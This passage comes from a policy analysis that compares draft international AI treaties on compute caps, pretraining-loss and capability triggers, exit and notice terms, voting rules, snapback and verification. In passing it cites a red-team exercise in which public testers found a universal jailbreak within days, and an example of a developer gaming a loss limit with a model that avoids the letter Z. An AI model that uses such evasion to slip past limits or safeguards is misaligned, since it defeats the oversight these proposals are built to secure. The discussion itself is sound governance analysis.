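| Duration | No end date | No end date | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Who can change the training limit | The head of the technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China by consensus | The head of the secretariat for 30 days, then a majority of a 15-member council | The parties, once they agree on conditions that a new organisation proposes |
| Scheduled review | Every three years | Every three years | At the end of the term |
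| Notice before leaving | 12 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Terms for leaving | Extraordinary events, and giving up large AI chip clusters | The same | Extraordinary events |

The exit terms in the first two drafts go well beyond those in any arms control agreement. During the 12 months, the departing state would have to help the others certify that it could no longer build dangerous systems. It would also have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, or disable them permanently. If credible evidence later showed that it was working towards superintelligence, other members could sabotage its data centres or, as a last resort, attack them.

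Scher and colleagues also give ordinary members very little say. Amendments take effect when the executive council agrees, and at first the council consists of the United States and China. A country such as France could be bound by a new text it had never voted for, and could escape only by giving up its chips. The sister draft protects ordinary members better, because any of them can block an amendment.

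Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a conditional treaty that would let developers train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and risk management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Such a treaty would be easier for governments to sign than a ban, but it relies on tests that are still immature. Scholefield and colleagues accept that evaluations cannot give complete confidence that a model is safe.

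### Finke's conditions for loosening the limits

Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria. A condition is accurate if the parties can meet it only when the danger has fallen, even though companies with money at stake will try to meet it without reducing the danger. It is verifiable if everyone can agree on whether the parties have met it. The other two criteria are how much freedom of decision the condition leaves each government and whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

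Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. That order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and expect large economic benefits from it. Less frightened governments would care more about their freedom to change course.

The grades in the table are Finke's. The scores are a simple illustration of how much the order of the criteria matters. High counts as 2, medium as 1 and low as 0, and the criteria are weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1 from first to last. The first score uses Finke's order, and the second puts sovereignty first, followed by verifiability, precedent and accuracy.

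| Condition for loosening | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Score, worried governments | Score, less worried governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | 13 | 9 |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | 11 | 11 |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | 9 | 14 |
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium | 9 | 9 |
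| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | 8 | 7 |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | 7 | 10 |

Worried governments would choose progress in preparedness, and less worried ones would choose a fixed time limit. An absence of incidents gets the second-best score, which looks too generous. Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and that a period without incidents under the limits is poor evidence of what would happen without them.

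Nobody can yet define how much progress in preparedness is enough. Finke considers requiring a model to resist attempts to make it produce harmful output. In a test Finke describes, hired attackers spent 3,000 hours without finding one method that worked on all ten harmful requests. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found such a method within five days.

Finke therefore leaves the definition for later. A new organisation would spend the five-year term writing conditions that cover AI systems acting outside human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties failed to agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

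This plan has the weakness that New START had in its last months. A government that wanted the cap to disappear would only have to reject the conditions and ignore the request for an extension. The cap could then lapse even if the organisation's experts had done excellent work for five years.

### How often to review a compute threshold

A cap on training compute weakens over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and compared models' scores with the compute used to train them. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

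If that continues, a run at a fixed cap after t years is equivalent to a run 6^t times larger at the start. After five years the factor is 6^5, or 7,776. The next table compares this with the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use.

| Time between reviews | Growth in effective training at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Three months | 1.3 | 1.6 |
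| One year | 3 | 6 |
| Three years | 27 | 216 |
| Five years | 243 | 7,776 |

The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from a yearly meeting in Geneva to revisions every couple of months. Either is far safer than a five-year wait. If training became six times as efficient each year, developers limited to runs 100 times smaller than today's largest would match today's capabilities in about two years and seven months.

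The calculation assumes that the cap does not slow research. It might, because laboratories need large runs to check that ideas that work on small models also work on big ones. The cap might also speed up work on efficiency, since that would be the main way left to improve. Scher and colleagues want to ban efficiency research because better algorithms would let AI become more capable despite the limit on compute. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, and their plan for enforcing the ban includes interviewing researchers and tracking where they work.

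The sixfold figure is also very uncertain. It is based on three families of Meta's Llama models, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Progress may have sped up since. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that one measure of OpenAI's progress has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A treaty should therefore require its technical staff to measure the rate every few months rather than specify a fixed rate.

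Lowering the cap to keep pace would require inspectors to monitor universities and small companies as well as a few dozen giant data centres. A cap of 10^25 operations would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^21 after five years. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could perform that many operations in less than a day at full speed.

### Capability triggers

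Compute is already a weak guide to which models are the most capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A treaty that used the 10^26 reporting threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order would not have covered those models.

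Kaplan discusses a different kind of limit, based on pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Developers can measure loss during training and use it to forecast how strong the model will be. This partly answers an objection from Scher and colleagues, who would prefer capability limits to compute limits but think nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

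The idea of a shared limit came from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and suggested that developers agree on limits that none would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At the pace Cotra and colleagues measured for 2022 to 2025, a developer would have taken about eleven months to cross that range. At the 2026 pace it would take about seven weeks, so a developer could cross it between quarterly reviews.

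Loss has serious gaps as a trigger:

- It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and follow instructions. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but very different capability scores. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, the difference between them equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.
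- Companies split text into pieces differently. Anthropic uses more pieces per word than OpenAI, which makes its loss per piece look lower, as Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out. An outside body could solve this by testing every model on the same text.
- Developers could cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would score infinitely badly on ordinary text and so stay under any limit. Auditors would notice that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones.

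Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, in which developers discover better training methods but cannot use them while the limit lasts. Capabilities could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party judges compliance, and would support it more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of its computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. In its example, the share falls from 66% to 20%.

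Triggers based on what AI can do in practice are even harder to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. In November 2026 the company told American regulators that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models", a day after publishing an assessment that its newest model had not met it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the statement to regulators concerns the company's overall progress. If rival governments had to apply the same wording to each other's companies, each would choose the interpretation that suited it.

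A treaty could reduce these problems by using several measures for different purposes. A developer that crossed a compute threshold or a loss limit would have to notify the others and accept an audit, and only the audit could stop the training. A false alarm would then waste some weeks of work, and a developer would have to evade more than one measure to go unnoticed.

### How much notice

Finke's four-month notice period matches the record for building a large data centre, and is meant to keep members ahead of a state outside the agreement. But the threat could also come from a member, because a cap on training runs does not stop a government from building. It could wait until its data centre was four months from completion before giving notice. If the other members started building then and matched the record, they would finish on the same day. But according to Finke, the fastest planned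 construction time for a gigawatt site is 12 months, and at that speed they would finish eight months later.

The gap between the two leading countries matters too. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. If the United States gave four months' notice and its progress stopped until the notice ran out, China would have to work at 1.75 times the usual American pace to catch up by then. If American research continued as normal, China would need to make 11 months of progress in four, which is 2.75 times that pace. With 12 months' notice, the figures fall to about 0.6 and 1.6.

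China would therefore have good reason to insist on the longer period and on a freeze that held throughout it. The United States might be content with four months because it has a lead to protect.

Members want a short notice period so that they can respond to outsiders, and a long one so that they have time to respond if another member withdraws. They could meet both needs if they could quickly vote to raise the cap when an outsider came close to it. Nobody would then have to leave the agreement to keep up, and notice could stay at 12 months. But a government that saw the threat first and failed to persuade the others would have to wait the full year to leave.

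### Making failure to agree hurt

EU lawmakers agreed on their 2026 amendment because the original dates in the AI Act would otherwise have applied. An AI treaty could have a similar fallback if its compute cap fell automatically each year, say by a factor of six, unless the parties voted to keep or raise it. Governments that wanted looser limits would then have to bargain for them, whereas under a fixed cap they could wait for better algorithms to allow more capable models with the same compute.

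An automatic cut would work well only if the estimate of efficiency gains behind it were accurate. If efficiency had not improved, the cap would be six times too strict after a year and would ban harmless work. If it had improved fiftyfold, the cap would still be about eight times too loose. A harsh default could also drive members out, so it has to harm them less than leaving would. Governments with no large developers would lose little from a cut, and might demand favours from the United States and China in return for voting to prevent it.

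### A secretariat and a voting rule

The scientific report on AI safety has continued under every summit host, and it has a permanent secretariat. A treaty needs a secretariat even more, because someone has to measure progress and recommend new limits between meetings. Governments could set up the secretariat before the treaty enters into force, as they did for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

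The drawbacks of a secretariat depend on what its staff may see. Scher and colleagues would give them supervised access to training code and data, which would make the secretariat a prime target for spies. That access would also offend the US government, which in New Delhi rejected global governance of AI.

A smaller secretariat could start with figures that companies are beginning to publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Collecting the same figures from every large developer would reveal few secrets, but the developers would have to agree on how to calculate the figures.

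The voting rule determines whether the secretariat's recommendations matter. Under the main draft, a new limit lapses after 30 days if either the United States or China objects, so either can block any change to extract concessions from the other. In the sister draft, ten of the 15 council members make a quorum, so six votes could change the limit for everyone, which neither superpower would accept.

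The Montreal Protocol suggests a compromise, because its members can vote to change numerical limits but not to add new kinds of duty. An AI treaty could let a large majority raise or lower the cap by up to a factor of ten a year, unless the United States and China both objected. Either country could be outvoted, but only within a range it had accepted when it joined. A tenfold annual increase would keep up with the central estimate of progress but not with the highest estimates. An outvoted superpower could also leave, so threatening to do so would still give it some leverage. National laws would have to apply new limits automatically, as the US Clean Air Act does for the Montreal Protocol.

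### Reviews between elections

Technical reviews held every few months will sometimes fall near elections, but that shouldn't matter if they only change numbers. Elections pose more risk to a review of the whole agreement, because they can replace the people who negotiated it or tempt candidates to attack it.

The proposed intervals fit badly with the American election calendar. If a treaty entered into force in 2027, reviews every three years would fall in 2030, 2033 and 2036, two of which are congressional election years. Finke's five-year term would end in 2032, a presidential election year.

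A review every four years, starting in autumn 2029, would always fall in the first year of an American presidential term and would avoid the Chinese Communist Party's five-yearly congresses until 2037. The president would have three years left to carry out what the parties agreed. But a new administration is often still appointing its staff in its first autumn, and may want to show that it has broken with its predecessor. The European Parliament also has an election in 2029. No schedule suits every party, and a treaty between the United States and China should probably give priority to those two countries' political calendars.

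### Snapback and the price of leaving

The Iran deal reversed the usual effect of a veto, so that sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them off. An AI treaty could similarly provide that, after a serious incident or a breach, a loosened cap would revert to its old level within 30 days unless the members voted to keep the new one. Governments might then agree to loosen caps sooner, knowing that one uncooperative member could not stop them from restoring the old ones.

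The same reversal would strengthen the 30-day emergency power in both drafts. An emergency limit now lapses unless the council approves it. If it stayed in force until the council voted to lift it, a single objection could not end it.

However, snapback cannot undo training. Once a company has a more capable model, and especially once anyone can download it, restoring the old cap can only prevent the next one. A rival could also use a false alarm to stall a competitor's training run, so the treaty would have to name someone to judge whether an alarm was valid, which Resolution 2231 did not do for Iran.

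The drafts would require a country to dismantle its AI computing power before leaving the treaty. That rule might work against a small country, but a large one would probably ignore it or refuse to join. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and it is difficult to imagine a president who wanted to leave agreeing to dismantle it first.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger mechanisms, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chip clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. These would deter countries from leaving without anyone having to enforce a promise. They would also give a rival power over data centres that hospitals, banks and armed forces use, and a hacker might gain control of the mechanisms. Stopping chip sales to a country once inspectors lost access there would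 be more acceptable, but it would hardly restrain the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

### Early rules could lock in mistakes

Critics of early regulation can point to the drafts. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues assumed that algorithms become three times more efficient each year. A month later, Ho and colleagues published a central estimate twice as high. If the higher figure is right, a five-year schedule based on the lower one would be 32 times too loose by its end.

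Adjustment clauses can correct a wrong number, but not a treaty that measures the wrong thing. A treaty signed in 2025 would probably have relied on training compute, just as developers were learning to get more from reinforcement learning and better algorithms. The proposed research ban could also do harm, because work that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful, and officials would have to decide whether the ban covered it.

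Waiting is also risky. Scher and colleagues argue that once developers have trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people use AI as well as how companies train it, which requires much more intrusive inspection. Chips also spread to more places every year. It is therefore sensible to agree early on the parts least likely to be wrong, such as the duty to report large training runs and the rules for changing limits, and to leave the choice of measure open to amendment.

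### Shallow promises and verification

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in a 1996 article, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, that governments keep most of their treaties largely because they sign ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Deeper agreements give members more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger punishments to survive.

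This fits the AI summit texts well. It also means that a clause that makes an AI agreement last could simply preserve a weak promise. But governments do sometimes accept deep limits that the other side can check. The naval powers of 1922 scrapped dozens of large warships, and the START treaty of 1991 obliged the United States and the Soviet Union each to retire more than four thousand warheads.

Faster detection can remove the incentive to cheat without any change in the punishment. Suppose an agreement has a year left to run and is worth 2 a month to a government, while breaking its training limit is worth 10 a month until the others find out and the agreement ends. If detection takes three months, the government gains 30 from cheating and loses nine months of cooperation, worth 18. If detection takes one month, it gains 10 and loses 22. With three-month detection, the agreement would need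 more than 18 months left to run for cheating to be a net loss.

Without inspection, voting rules and notice periods bind only governments that would have complied anyway. Some of the technology for checking compliance exists. Scher and colleagues would start with inspectors in data centres and move to tamper-proof monitoring on the chips once it is reliable. Dean and Larsen estimate that careful audits could measure how companies divide their computing power with an error of about 6%, even if the companies tried to mislead the auditors.

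Secret military sites are harder to inspect, because inspectors must first know they exist. New START's limits stayed in force after its inspections stopped. An AI treaty should make its limits depend on inspections, so that members can suspend their own obligations as soon as inspectors lose access.

### Whether informal talks would do better

Informal exchanges have been faster than treaties so far. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures on 22 November 2026, and Kaplan responded with Anthropic's on 4 December. Neither step needed government ratification. Officials who meet often may also learn to trust each other's figures, and they can drop a bad idea without amending a treaty.

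The same freedom lets the talks lapse. The United States and China promised an exchange on AI by November, and neither has announced that it took place. OpenAI and Anthropic could also stop publishing their figures whenever competition became uncomfortable. Informal talks therefore seem best suited to work that requires little sacrifice, such as agreeing on how to measure a training run, and a poor way to hold anyone to a demanding limit.

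Scher and colleagues accept most of this and describe an informal start. Leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. The United States and China would then tell each other about their largest training runs in advance, and would test inspection methods before accepting any limits. The two governments could begin the advance notices now, through the incident channel they announced in September. A year of notices would show whether they count training operations the same way, which they would have to settle before a cap could apply to either.
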